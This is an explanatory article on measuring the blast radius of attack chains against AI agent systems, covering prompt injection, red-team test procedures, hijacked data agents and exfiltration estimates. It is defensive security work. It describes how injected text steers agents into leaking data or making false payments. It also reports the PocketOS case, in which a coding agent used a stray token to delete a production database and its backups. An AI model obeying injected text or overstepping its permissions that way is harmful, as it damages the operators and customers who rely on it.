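# Measuring the blast radius of attack chains against AI systems

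## What a blast radius is and how it differs from likelihood and severity

In computer security, the blast radius of an attack is what an attacker can reach and affect after gaining control of one part of a system. It covers the damage the attacker could then do, taking that first success as given. Security teams apply the measure to systems built around AI models because companies now give those models database access, passwords and the ability to send messages or move money. An attacker who can steer the model can use all of these too.

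### Agents, tools and attack chains

An AI model on its own turns text into text. An agent is software in which a model also chooses actions and carries them out. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes an agent as a model in a loop with tools, which acts over many steps with limited or delayed human review. Huang (2025), lead author of a guide to testing agents, illustrates the difference with two requests. If a user asks a chatbot to summarise recent research on quantum computing, it writes a summary. If a user asks an agent to watch the field and report any announced breakthrough in error correction, it searches databases, stores what it finds, checks again later and sends an email.

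A tool is a function the agent can call, such as the database search or the email sender. The agent calls its tools under an identity, which is the account, token or role that determines what it may do in other systems. The identity stays the same no matter who controls the agent. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, gives the example of an agent with permission to read email. The agent can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, depending on the content it has processed.

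Prompt injection exploits this. The attacker puts text into something the model will read, and the model follows it as if it came from the operator. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) lists web pages, emails, documents and log entries among the places where such text can appear. It also explains that the text is hard to filter out because the material an agent retrieves is supposed to influence its answer, so influence alone doesn't mark a text as hostile.

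The foothold is the first component an attacker controls or can steer. An attack chain is the sequence of steps from the foothold to the final effect, where each step makes the next one possible.

In a hypothetical company, a support agent reads customer email and can reach a ticket system and a customer database of 200,000 records. The support agent shares a memory store, where agents keep notes for later, with a billing agent. The billing agent also reads tickets and can write to the payment ledger. The company has divided 100 points of importance among the components: 30 for the database, 5 for the tickets, 0 for the memory store, 15 for the billing agent and 50 for the ledger.

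One attack chain through this system starts with an email containing hidden instructions. The support agent reads it and writes a false note into the shared memory. The billing agent reads the note and enters a payment. The memory store scores 0 because nothing in it is worth stealing, but this chain wouldn't work without it. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) describes the same route in general terms, where a compromised agent uses its legitimate write access to contaminate knowledge shared by the whole system.

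### Potential and realised radius

The potential blast radius is everything an attacker could reach and affect from a stated foothold. The realised blast radius is what an attacker, or a tester acting as one, actually reached and affected.

A statement of blast radius has to include the attacker's foothold. An attacker who starts in the billing agent can write to the ledger immediately. One who starts in the support agent can directly reach the database, the tickets and the memory store, which together account for 35 of the 100 points, but can reach the other 65 only by also steering the billing agent.

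A realised radius is a lower bound on the potential radius. Suppose a test gets the support agent to leak forty records before the agent refuses to continue. The realised radius is forty records, but the agent's identity still has access to all 200,000, and a differently worded email might extract them.

Estimates of the potential radius can also be too low, usually because someone has simply read the permissions off a list. Nagaraj and Lee borrow a distinction from banking to address this. Banks count part of a customer's unused credit line as exposure because a customer in trouble may draw on it. An agent's dormant permissions, unused tools and routes to higher privileges are similar, because an attacker will try all of them. Nagaraj and Lee therefore propose measuring stressed exposure instead of nominal exposure, using a "capability conversion factor" to convert nominal to stressed. They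 give no measured value for that factor.

### Attack surface, likelihood and severity

The attack surface is the set of ways an attacker can get in. Huang's list for agents includes the agent's control system, its knowledge base, its goals and instructions, its connections to outside systems and its communication with other agents. The attack surface and the blast radius can change independently. The invented company would increase only the surface by letting its support agent read a second inbox, and only the radius by giving the agent permission to delete database records.

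Likelihood and severity are easier to confuse with the radius, and Nagaraj and Lee have the clearest separation. They start from the formula banks use for expected credit losses, which multiplies the probability of default, the share of the money lost in a default and the amount exposed. Their version for agents is

expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius.

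The probability depends on how long the agent runs unsupervised. If each step carries a chance h of a harmful action, the chance of at least one in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at 0.004 and twelve steps, the figures of their own simulation for financial harm in normal operation, that comes to about 4.7 per cent, and with twenty-four steps to about 9.2. (Nagaraj and Lee call this growth super-linear, but on their formula doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the risk.)

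Blast radius in this scheme is a count of what lies within the action's scope, in records, accounts, systems or dollars. Severity is the magnitude of the harm, reduced by the chance that someone detects it in time and repairs it. Two attacks on the customer database can have the same radius of 200,000 records but very different severity, because the company can undo a deletion from a good backup but can't undo the theft of a copy.

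Even this paper doesn't fully separate blast radius from severity, since elsewhere it describes severity as roughly reversibility times blast radius. Detection is also part of severity here, though a security team will usually want to measure it separately because different people and equipment are responsible for it.

The factors are distinct but not independent, because a successful attack makes harmful actions more likely, makes the damage harder to repair, and widens its reach. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an attack cuts recoverability from 0.85 to 0.25 and multiplies the blast radius by 2.5. Multiplying the separate averages gives an expected financial loss of $838 per session, while the true average is $1,775. The parameters are illustrative, so the twofold gap is not an estimate for any real system, but multiplying the three averages should underestimate the loss wherever attacks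 affect the factors in this way.

### Definitions that disagree

Writers on agent security define blast radius differently, but many treat it as a set of resources. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines it as the resources within an agent's scope whose "blast" values fit within the agent's remaining budget. The operator's infrastructure assigns each resource this value, a number from 0 to 1, at deployment. The paper uses this definition to prove that a sub-agent's radius always lies within that of the agent that delegated to it. This guarantee is useful but covers only delegation, so it doesn't apply to the invented company, where the agents share a memory store but neither delegates to the other. The set can also overstate what an agent could affect in a single run. If an agent has a remaining budget of 0.5, the set includes both a database valued at 0.4 and a ledger valued at 0.3, even though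 acting on either would leave too little budget for the other.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) measures blast radius with a single number, the Blast Radius Index. The index is a weighted sum of data exfiltration, file system changes and privilege escalation, with weights that sum to 1. Each term measures the volume of assets already compromised, so the index measures a realised radius, although the survey introduces it as a gauge of potential damage. A false payment in the ledger also does not clearly fit any of the three terms.

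*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines the radius more unusually, as the largest distance between any two actions open to an agent. The paper usefully separates an agent's direct radius from its effective one, and in its worked example one agent's effective radius is four times its direct radius. But the formula measures the spread of an agent's options rather than the harm they can do. It sets the radius to zero for any agent with fewer than two actions, so an agent whose only possible action is to wipe the database would score zero.

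Jarmak's definition is the most practical of these. She defines the radius as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorisation decision is required. A plain set of reachable things has no such stopping point, since an attacker with enough time and further break-ins might reach almost anything. If the invented company required a person to approve each ledger entry, the ledger would drop out of the radius and the total reachable from the support agent would fall from 100 points to 50. The weakness of this definition is that it depends on reviewers actually checking each request. Jarmak warns that a stream of nearly identical requests trains them to approve by reflex, and approval of that kind does not reduce the radius.

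These definitions can be partly reconciled. The blast radius is first defined as a set, and its members can then be weighted. Anyone who stops the count at an approval should specify which approval.

### From cloud engineering to AI agents

Cloud engineers used the term before anyone applied it to agents, and their usage did not require an attacker. *Transforming monoliths with cell-based architecture* (Begg and Kang, 2025), a slide deck from Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines it as the maximum impact of a system failure or a faulty change. *Blast Radius* (2021), a blog post, relays a press report on an AWS keynote that gave an example from hardware. Large backup power supplies needed their own battery room, and a problem there could affect a great deal of equipment at once, so AWS put a small unit in every rack. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, which describes how to test live systems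 by deliberately breaking them, requires engineers to keep the fallout of such experiments small.

The same approach is used in software. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* recommends running several isolated copies of a service, each for a portion of the customers, so that a failure affects fewer of them. Begg and Kang express the blast radius as a percentage, so five customers spread over five partitions give a blast radius of 20 per cent. That figure is easy to compute because the engineers set the boundaries in advance. The boundaries between agents are harder to find, since influence also passes through notes, tickets and anything else that one agent writes and another reads.

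Because the term comes from engineering, it also applies when an agent goes wrong with no attacker present. Jarmak relays a practitioner's account from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a production database and its backups in nine seconds. The story is self-reported, and the public account doesn't reconstruct what instructions reached the agent, so an injected instruction remains possible. The blast radius is the same either way, because the same credentials gave access to both the database and the backups, however separate they looked on the architecture diagram. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) lists other causes of failure that need no attacker, including actions that are safe individually but dangerous together, and unexpected interactions between tools.

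So the definition still works for accidents if "foothold" can also mean the component that malfunctions. Likelihood has to be estimated separately for attacks and accidents, because an attacker searches for the path to the ledger, while a malfunctioning agent only makes mistakes close to its task. Accidents probably reach less of the potential radius on average, though the lost backups show that they can also follow the worst path.

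A chatbot with no tools presents the opposite problem, because its potential blast radius is close to nil but the harm may still be grave. Suppose someone jailbreaks it, that is, talks it past its safety training, and obtains instructions for making a poison. The attack can reach only the conversation itself and whatever documents the operator loaded into it, and the harm depends on a reader deciding to act. It is probably best to accept this small radius, because counting everyone who might read a dangerous text as "reached" would leave the radius with no limit, and severity already covers the harm. However, a team should check that a chatbot described as having no tools has no other way to send data out. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* notes that an agent able to render Markdown, a simple formatting language, might embed malicious image links in its replies. When the reader's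 device loads such an image, the link can carry parts of the conversation to the attacker's server.

### What testers do, and the units they need

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, turned the idea into test procedures in its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, released on 28 May 2025. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Huang led the guide, which has seven groups of tests in a section called "Agent Impact Chain and Blast Radius".

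A tester first plants a simulated weakness, such as stolen credentials, in a low-privilege agent and tracks how far the effects spread. The tester uses that agent's credentials to try connected systems, forges or hijacks messages between agents, and sends malicious commands through channels the agent normally uses. The guide includes repeat runs with agents of different privilege levels to simulate different points of entry. Other tests check whether the compromised agent can reach unrelated systems or data, whether an alert fires at each stage of a chain reaction, and whether staff can combine logs from several systems to find the source. Finally, the tester isolates the agent, confirms that it can no longer interact with anything, brings it back and watches how it behaves.

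The section gives no unit or formula, and Huang excludes risk assessment and prioritisation from the guide's scope. Without a unit for each thing the tests observe, two companies could run every test and still be unable to say whose system did worse.

| Dimension | What it records | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Access gained | Resources the attacker can use from the foothold | Number of resources |
| Privilege level | What the attacker can do to each resource | Rank on an ordered scale, such as read, write, administer |
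| Data exposed | Information the attacker can read or copy | Number of records, by type |
| Lateral movement | Spread from one compromised component to others | Number of further components compromised |
| Likelihood of detection | Chance that defenders notice the chain before a stated point in it | Probability from 0 to 1 |
| Effectiveness of containment | Reach or harm that a control removes, against the same chain without it | Percentage |

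Combining these units requires a decision about what matters. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no defensible exchange rate converts an exposed customer record into dollars or compliance breaches, and that setting one hides a value judgement in a constant. The invented company's importance points are such constants. Giving the ledger 50 points and the database 30 means judging that false payments would do more harm than the loss of 200,000 customer records. A hospital with the same software would probably rank the database higher.

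## Access gained and privilege level

In the invented company, the support agent and the billing agent can each use three resources directly, so they score the same on a count of resources, even though only the billing agent can pay out money.

Privileges are the operations an attacker can perform on each resource they can access, usually read, write, delete, execute (run a program or command) and grant rights to others. Security teams often rank these, but the ranking is rough. The right to write doesn't always include the right to read, since some identities can add entries to a log they can't read. The right to execute code includes every right of the account that runs the code. The right to grant rights is the hardest to rank, because an attacker who holds it may be able to acquire all the others. It is safer to record every permitted operation for each resource and use a rank only in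 a summary.

### Estimating effective permissions

An identity's effective permissions cover everything it can do, either directly or through other identities that act for it. They are usually broader than the permissions listed for the account.

To estimate the access and privilege level an attacker would gain, a team starts by listing the agent's identities and tokens (strings that a program presents in place of a password). The list should include credentials nobody meant the agent to use, such as a token in a file on the same machine, because an attacker who steers the agent can make it search for them. Jarmak also includes file permissions, network routes and any service that will act on the agent's behalf.

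The team then expands inherited and delegated rights, since an account inherits rights from its groups and roles and may be able to take on further roles. In Jarmak's example, an agent with no right to delete backups might still assume a backup administrator's role, edit the policy that governs identities, fetch a stored administrator's token, or ask an unrestricted helper service to delete them. The team adds the rights each route brings, checks what those rights make possible, and repeats this until a pass adds nothing new. This can be hard to finish. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* recalls that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in 1976 that deciding whether someone can ever acquire a given right is difficult in general, unless the system restricts how rights may change.

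The team also counts what the agent can do through its tools. A tool often runs under its own identity, so the agent can use it to do anything that the tool accepts and the tool's identity allows. For example, if a tool named "look up order" runs any database query the agent writes, the agent effectively has all the rights of the tool's database account.

The team subtracts from this total only the access that something outside the model blocks, such as the operating system, the database or the cloud provider. A warning in the prompt doesn't reduce the total, because the agent still has the same credentials. In one of Jarmak's benchmarks, the operating system refused the agent's attempts to write to the repository files because they belonged to a different user, so a team could subtract that write access.

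Shi and colleagues give a formal reason to be cautious about excluding actions from the blast radius just because the agent seems unlikely to take them. They imagine an agent whose prompt tells it to simulate an arbitrary program and to perform a forbidden deletion only if the program halts. A checker that could tell in advance whether every such agent was safe would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This result concerns arbitrary agents, so useful predictions about a particular agent may still be possible. The proof also matters only if the agent's identity has the right to perform the deletion, because otherwise nobody needs to predict whether it will.

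The resulting estimate is still untested, and Jarmak recommends checking both what the system blocks and what it allows. In the first test, the agent attempts a prohibited write under its ordinary identity, and the system must block it. In the second, an identity with temporary extra rights attempts its one approved action, which must succeed, and the neighbouring destructive actions, which must fail. The results hold only for the configuration tested, so the team must repeat the tests after any change to a role, token or tool.

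Teams underestimate access when they miss a stray token or a helper service, and overestimate it when they count permissions for resources that no network route reaches. They also tend to treat read-only access as safe, although anything the agent reads can leave the company in its output.

### The confused deputy

A helper service that deletes something for an agent with no right to delete it is an example of a confused deputy, a program induced to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy, who tells what he calls a nearly true story in *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, which sold computer time. According to University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a compiler translated users' programs and recorded their processor time in a billing file that only the compiler, not the users, could write to. The compiler also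 let users choose a file for its debugging output. If a user named the billing file, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had the right to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

Agents can fail in the same way. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies data agents, which answer questions by querying databases and running code. Many deployments connect the agent to the database through one shared account that can read far more than most users are allowed to see. In the paper's example, a user who has no right to see taxpayers' personal details asks for a data dictionary with sample rows from every tax table. The agent reads the restricted table through the shared account and returns the rows. The database can't stop this because the shared account doesn't identify which user made the request.

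Tymshare's problem could have been solved by having the system check the user's own rights before writing the debugging output. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that the equivalent problem in language models can be solved. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls them "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that system designers can only reduce the risk and the impact. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the agency recommends setting fixed safeguards on what a model can do and giving it no more privilege than the parties it interacts with.

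That last recommendation is hard to apply to the support agent. The agent handles email from anyone, and a customer is entitled to see one record at most, so the agent's rights would have to change with every message. As long as they stay fixed, an estimate has to treat the agent's whole authority as available to anyone who emails it.

### What hijacked data agents reached

Wang and colleagues also measured how far hijacked data agents got. They planted malicious SQL (the language of database queries) and program code in stored data, and forged claims about access rights. They ran long sessions that pushed the security rules out of the model's attention, and combined individually permitted queries to reconstruct protected records. These made up six techniques with 25 attacks each, so each of four open-source systems faced 150 hijacking cases. The researchers graded each case by the broadest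 unauthorised effect in the execution trace, on a scale from BR0 to BR4. The published percentages convert to these counts:

| Level | Broadest effect | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT | DeepAnalyze | LAMBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR0 | None (blocked) | 114 | 89 | 115 | 95 |
| BR1 | The current response | 10 | 16 | 5 | 19 |
| BR2 | Later turns of the session | 12 | 28 | 26 | 29 |
| BR3 | The agent's container or sandbox | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
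| BR4 | The host machine, the network or files outside the workspace | 14 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

DB-GPT had the most successful hijacks, 61 out of 150, but none reached the host. It runs generated code in a Docker container, which is isolated from the rest of the machine, and 17 attacks stopped there. DeepAnalyze runs generated code inside its own process with no sandbox. The three systems where attackers took control of the host have no cases at BR3, presumably because there was no barrier to stop an attack at that level.

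DataInterpreter shows the opposite pattern. It blocked 114 cases, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to limited functionality, since it often failed to connect the task to the database and the attack never reached its target. Of the 36 hijacks that had an effect, 14 reached the host. Attacks that reach the host can install scheduled jobs that keep triggering the attacker's actions. Hijacks succeeded most often against DB-GPT, but the furthest level they reached there was the lowest of the four systems.

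These realised radii are lower bounds, since the researchers fixed all the attacks before running them and did not adapt them to any system's defences. Seventeen cases are too few to show that the container is secure. If each had a 5 per cent chance of escape, there would still be about a 42 per cent chance of seeing none. Nobody reran DB-GPT without its container, so the comparison between different systems doesn't isolate the container's effect.

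Attacks succeeded much more often with some underlying models than with others. On DB-GPT, code injection succeeded in 68 per cent of cases with DeepSeek-V3.2 and in 16 per cent with GPT-5.2. However, a successful attack runs inside the same container with either model.

Wang and colleagues also tested two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent. Databricks resisted nearly every hijack attempt. The researchers could report only success rates for both services, because grading the blast radius requires execution traces that neither service exposes. A customer who wants to measure it would have to get the traces from the provider.

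The scale's own weakness is that it ranks attacks by where the effect occurs, regardless of what the effect is. An agent that prints the taxpayers' personal details in a single reply would apparently score BR1, while one that leaves an empty file outside its workspace would score BR4. The levels measure escape from the agent's environment well, but a team still has to record the privileges separately.

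### Direct and effective reach

The BR levels also don't show whether a hijacked agent could steer another agent. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* accounts for this by calculating two radii. The direct radius covers an agent's own actions, and the effective radius adds the actions of every agent it can influence.

The paper arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0 and smaller units below it. The distance between two actions depends on the smallest unit that contains both of their resources. If that unit has depth D, then

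distance = 2^−(2D + 1) × a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2.

In the worked example, one agent can write to the wire transfers and to a queue of signing authorisations. The smallest unit containing both is Finance, at depth 2. The direct radius is the largest distance between any two of the agent's own actions. With a sensitivity factor of 1.75, it is 1.75 × 1/32 = 0.0546875. A second agent reads the queue and can also read a release manifest in Engineering. The smallest unit containing the wire transfers and the manifest is Operations, at depth 1, so the first agent's effective radius is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875.

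The formula multiplies the base distance by four for every step up the tree, so this fourfold increase means that the agent's influence now crosses one more boundary on the organisation chart, not that the harm is four times as great.

Because the distance measures only the spread of access, weighted by sensitivity, it largely ignores privilege. Reading a resource and deleting it are at distance zero from each other, a limitation the paper acknowledges and leaves to future work. If the second agent could delete the manifest as well as read it, the first agent's effective radius would stay at 0.21875. If the second agent could delete the manifest but not read it, the radius would drop to 0.0546875, making the system look safer even though a destructive right had replaced a harmless one. This happens because the paper counts one agent's influence on another through a shared resource only if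 the distance between something the first can write and something the second can read reaches a threshold, which the example sets at 0.21875. Without the right to read the manifest, the link between the agents would fall below that threshold.

The paper's treatment of the direction of influence is more defensible. When two agents share a resource, influence runs only from the one that writes to the one that reads. When they can message each other directly, the paper assumes influence runs both ways. This applies even if one agent only gives tasks and the other only performs them, because the second agent's reply is also text and may contain an injected instruction.

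Assuming two-way influence seems right for agents that exchange free text. It is too cautious if ordinary code limits the reply to "done" or "failed", because such a reply can't carry an instruction. The paper's model doesn't yet account for content filtering, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The excess caution also makes the effective radius less useful. In a group of agents linked only by two-way influence, every agent can reach every other, so they all have the same radius and it can't be used to identify the worst foothold. The worked example contains no direct messages, so it doesn't show how often this would happen. A reasonable compromise is to assume two-way influence by default and remove the reverse link only where something outside the AI model restricts the reply.

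### Irreversible actions

Two identities with the same right to delete can do very different amounts of damage, depending on whether anyone can undo the deletion. A case from April 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish whether a deletion can be undone. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found a token in an unrelated file and sent one request, which deleted the production database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. This is almost certainly the nine-second deletion that Jarmak reports secondhand without naming the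 company.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also delete any volume in the account. Crane blames Railway for offering no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but the steps for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Both accounts may be fair. In Abdelwahab's description, Railway's workspace and project tokens restrict which resources a program can use, but only the permissions for third-party apps restrict what it can do to them. A project token limited to the test environment should have protected the production database, but perhaps not the test data.

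The accounts also differ on whether the loss was permanent. Crane wrote about a day after the deletion, when the newest backup he could restore was three months old. In the version Jarmak relays, the backups were unrecoverable. Abdelwahab, writing later, reports that Railway recovered all the data. Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and he explains that the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The data loss was therefore temporary, but Crane's customers had by then spent a Saturday handing out rental cars without access to their recent bookings.

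Whether a deletion was reversible also depended on the method used. A volume deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while the same deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Another customer had run into this on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the window now covers the programming interface too.

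For each route to an action, a team should therefore record who can undo the action, how long they have, and whether the identity that performed it can also destroy the means of undoing it. Jarmak's rule is that no credential available to an agent should be able to delete, rewrite or replace recovery material, or shorten the time the company keeps it. A good test of the new arrangement would be to delete a volume and then try to empty the 48-hour holding area with the same token.

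### The support agent's permissions

Suppose the invented company lets its support agent read the customer database, read and write tickets and memory notes, and answer customers by email. The table also includes what the support agent could do by steering the billing agent.

| Resource | Points | Read | Write | Irreversible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | 30 | Yes | No | Disclosure of records |
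| Tickets | 5 | Yes | Yes | Disclosure (staff can restore edited tickets from the history) |
| Memory store | 0 | Yes | Yes | None in the store itself |
| Billing agent | 15 | No | By steering it through notes or tickets | None in the agent itself |
| Payment ledger | 50 | No | Through the billing agent | Payments that have left the bank |

The support agent can directly reach resources worth 35 points, but it can change only 5 points' worth. Including what it could change through the billing agent raises that to 70. This assumes the billing agent complies, and the probability that it does should be counted in the lateral movement estimate. Resources worth 85 points could be affected irreversibly. The database is included only because the agent can send email, which would let an attacker take the records out and keep them.

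The table also shows a second route to the ledger. The attack chain through the company used a false note in the memory store, but the billing agent also reads tickets, which the support agent can write. Removing the support agent's right to write notes would therefore leave all 70 points in reach.

The database row needs a different change: the database itself should limit lookups to the customer who sent the email. The agent would still have access to the same three resources with the same privileges, but an attacker could reach only one record at a time instead of 200,000. Merely instructing the agent to observe that limit would not reduce what an attacker could reach.

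## How much data is exposed

An attacker steering the invented company's support agent could reach all 200,000 customer records, but would probably not get them all out. Breach reports often give a single number of "exposed" records, which can mean any of three quantities. Data reachable is everything the agent could retrieve under its identity. Data read is what the agent retrieved while the attacker was steering it. Data exfiltrated is what ended up where an unauthorised person can access it.

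A hijacked agent can read data without the attacker seeing it. In an ordinary break-in, someone who logs into a database with a stolen password sees each record as they open it, but an attacker who hijacks the support agent by email sees nothing until the agent sends something out.

Data can also leave the company without reaching an attacker. If the company rents its model from an outside provider, every record the agent reads goes to that provider. These records probably shouldn't count as exfiltrated unless the attacker can also get into the provider's systems.

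### A thirty-minute attack

Suppose the support agent's database tool returns 50 records per call, the agent makes 20 calls a minute, and the attacker has 30 minutes before the company notices and stops the agent. At 1,000 records a minute, the agent reads 30,000 records. If its outgoing email can carry 100 records a minute, it sends out 3,000 in that time.

After t minutes,

read = the smaller of (records reachable) and (reading rate × t)

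exfiltrated = the smaller of (records read) and (outgoing rate × t).

These formulas assume that every call returns new records and that email is the only way out. At these rates the agent would need 3 hours and 20 minutes to read the whole database, and more than 33 hours to send it. Each control changes different numbers:

| Control | Reachable | Read | Exfiltrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
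| Database returns only the sender's own record | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool allows 10 calls a minute instead of 20 | 200,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| Tool returns 1 record per call instead of 50 | 200,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Company stops the agent after 10 minutes | 200,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Outgoing filter catches every record | 200,000 | 30,000 | 0 |

Email can carry out at most 100 records a minute, so a limit on reading reduces exfiltration only if it is below that rate. Halving the number of read calls still leaves enough records to reach the email limit, so the same number are exfiltrated.

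Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend the database limit and filtering personal details out of whatever the agent sends. The support agent has access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, a combination they warn against giving to any one agent.

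The agent's job is to answer customers, so removing its email access isn't an option. Limiting its replies to the person who wrote in doesn't help when that person is the attacker. The table also assumes an ideal filter. A real one might miss records that the attacker has instructed the agent to disguise, for example by encoding them.

The 27,000 records that the agent read but didn't send may still be at risk. If the attacker had the agent save them in tickets or in the shared memory store, anything that reads from either place could leak them later. The team has to find and delete these copies before it can treat the exfiltrated count as final.

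### Data altered or planted

An attack can also do damage without taking any data. Measuring its effect on integrity (whether the data is still correct) requires a fourth count, the number of entries the attacker changed, deleted or added. For an agent, this count includes entries in its memory and in its retrieval store, the documents it searches before answering.

A single planted entry can keep exposing data long after the attack. In *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, testers used a permissions flaw to plant a malicious prompt in another person's user profile. The AI agent then emailed that person's private data to the testers every time the person logged in. The exfiltrated count therefore grows with every login, even though the altered count stays at one.

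A team should record how many later runs read each planted entry and what those runs did. If a billing agent reads a false note in shared memory in forty runs before anyone removes it, the team has to check all forty for false payments. To find those runs, it needs a log of which entries each run retrieved. In a test, the team can estimate how many entries the attack alters by copying every store the agent can write to, running the attack and comparing the contents afterwards.

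Backups that the agent's credentials can't reach let the company undo an attacker's changes, though they don't reduce the number of entries the attacker can alter. The company still has to know when the attack began, because a backup made after the false note arrived will restore the note too.

### Sensitivity, copies and secrets

Suppose 10,000 of the 200,000 customer records include bank details and the rest contain only names and email addresses. If the agent sends out 3,000 records at random, about 150 will include bank details. If the attacker tells it to send the records with bank details first, all 3,000 will include them.

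Sensitivity weights capture the difference between a random theft and a targeted one. With a weight of 1 for contact details and 10 for bank details, the random theft scores 4,350 and the targeted one 30,000, though both took 3,000 records. The weight of 10 is a judgement, and a weight of 100 would widen the gap from about seven times to about seventeen. The team should publish the count for each type of record next to the weighted total so that readers can apply their own weights. A test that pulls records at random will understate what a deliberate attacker would get.

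Copies can inflate the count of people exposed. The 600 tool calls in the half-hour return 30,000 rows, but if the agent kept repeating one query, those rows might cover only 50 customers. The same customer may also appear in the database, a ticket and a memory note. The team should count distinct people to measure disclosure, and keep a separate list of copies to know what to clean up.

One badly defined count can make up most of a total. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the number of people affected by breaches in education at 279.5 million. A single listing, for a breach at the education software company Instructure, accounts for 275 million of them, and that figure is for "users". If some people had more than one account, the listing overstates the number of people affected, and the sector total is too high by nearly the same proportion.

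Counting records doesn't work for secrets such as passwords, access tokens and the keys that programs use to call a service. In another of Mandiant's tests, a flaw in a chatbot's tool let the testers recover one key, which the agent used to query sensitive service tickets. The key would count as a single record, but it matters because it gives access to those tickets, just as the token in the PocketOS case mattered because it could delete a production database.

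The team should treat each exposed secret as a new foothold and estimate the effective permissions from there. Suppose an employee of the invented company once pasted a token for the payment ledger into a ticket. An attacker who controlled the support agent could read the token and, if the ledger accepts it from outside, make payments without steering the billing agent. That token would raise the points within direct reach from 35 to 85. If two secrets open the same system, the system still counts once, and a secret that expired before anyone could use it adds nothing. A stolen secret can also extend the radius beyond the company that lost it, as tokens stolen from the sales chat product Salesloft Drift did in 2025.

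### What logs can establish

A team can work out which data was reachable from permissions, without any logs. It needs a log of the tool's responses, or at least of its queries and the number of rows returned, to establish what the agent read. It needs a log of outgoing traffic, with destinations and ideally contents, to establish what data left the system. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend keeping every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter. Such a log becomes another copy of the customer data, so it needs the same protection as the database.

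When logs are incomplete, the team should report a range and give the evidence for each end. Suppose the invented company's mail log covers only the last 10 of the 30 minutes and shows 1,000 records leaving. Up to 2,000 more could have left by email during the missing 20 minutes. The team can report that at least 1,000 records left, and at most 3,000 if email was the only way out. If it can't rule out another route, the upper limit is the 30,000 records that the agent read. Without a log of what the agent read, the upper limit depends on the tool's maximum speed and how long the attack lasted. If the team doesn't know the duration either, the upper limit is all 200,000 records. A statement that the company "found no evidence" of exfiltration means little if it kept no logs that would have shown it.

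Even a complete traffic log can be misleading, because stolen data may go to a destination the company has approved. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a Mandiant test of an internal assistant that managed a company's code repositories and the systems that build and release its software. The testers persuaded the assistant it was part of an authorised security test and gave it a token for a repository they controlled on GitHub, a code-hosting service. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the assistant could copy sensitive internal repositories to the testers' account.

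Copying repositories to and from an approved code host is ordinary work for such an assistant. A log that records only the domain and the volume would probably have shown nothing unusual, and a team relying on it would have concluded that no data was exfiltrated. The log also has to record which account received the data and whose token authorised the transfer. Help Net Security doesn't report how much code was taken. A count of repositories wouldn't be enough to measure the exposure, because the team would still have to search them for passwords and tokens.

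### Multiplying records by a price

Managers and insurers often want the damage expressed in money, and the simplest estimate is the number of records multiplied by an average cost per record. In an interview with TechTarget, Severski of the Cyentia Institute, a firm that analyses breach data, criticised a report that had multiplied some 33 billion "potentially exposed" records by $150, which comes to about $5 trillion.

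The estimated cost of an attack can depend more on which records the team counts than on the price per record. At $150 a record, the thirty-minute attack on the invented company costs $450,000 if the team counts the records exfiltrated, $4.5 million if it counts the records read, and $30 million if it counts the records reachable.

The best-known prices per record come from *Cost of a Data Breach*, an annual study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. For its 2014 US figure, Ponemon divided the total losses of the companies it studied, about $357 million, by the 1.77 million records they had lost, which gave $201 per record. Jay Jacobs tested this method in Data Driven Security's *Analyzing Ponemon Cost of Data Breach*, using Ponemon's data on 115 breaches from the 2013 and 2014 editions. A flat price per record explained 13 per cent of the variation in losses in the 2013 data and 2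 per cent in the 2014 data. For comparison, Jacobs found that height alone explains about 25 per cent of the variation in people's weight.

He then fitted a line to the logarithms of both quantities:

ln(loss) = 7.68 + 0.76 × ln(records)

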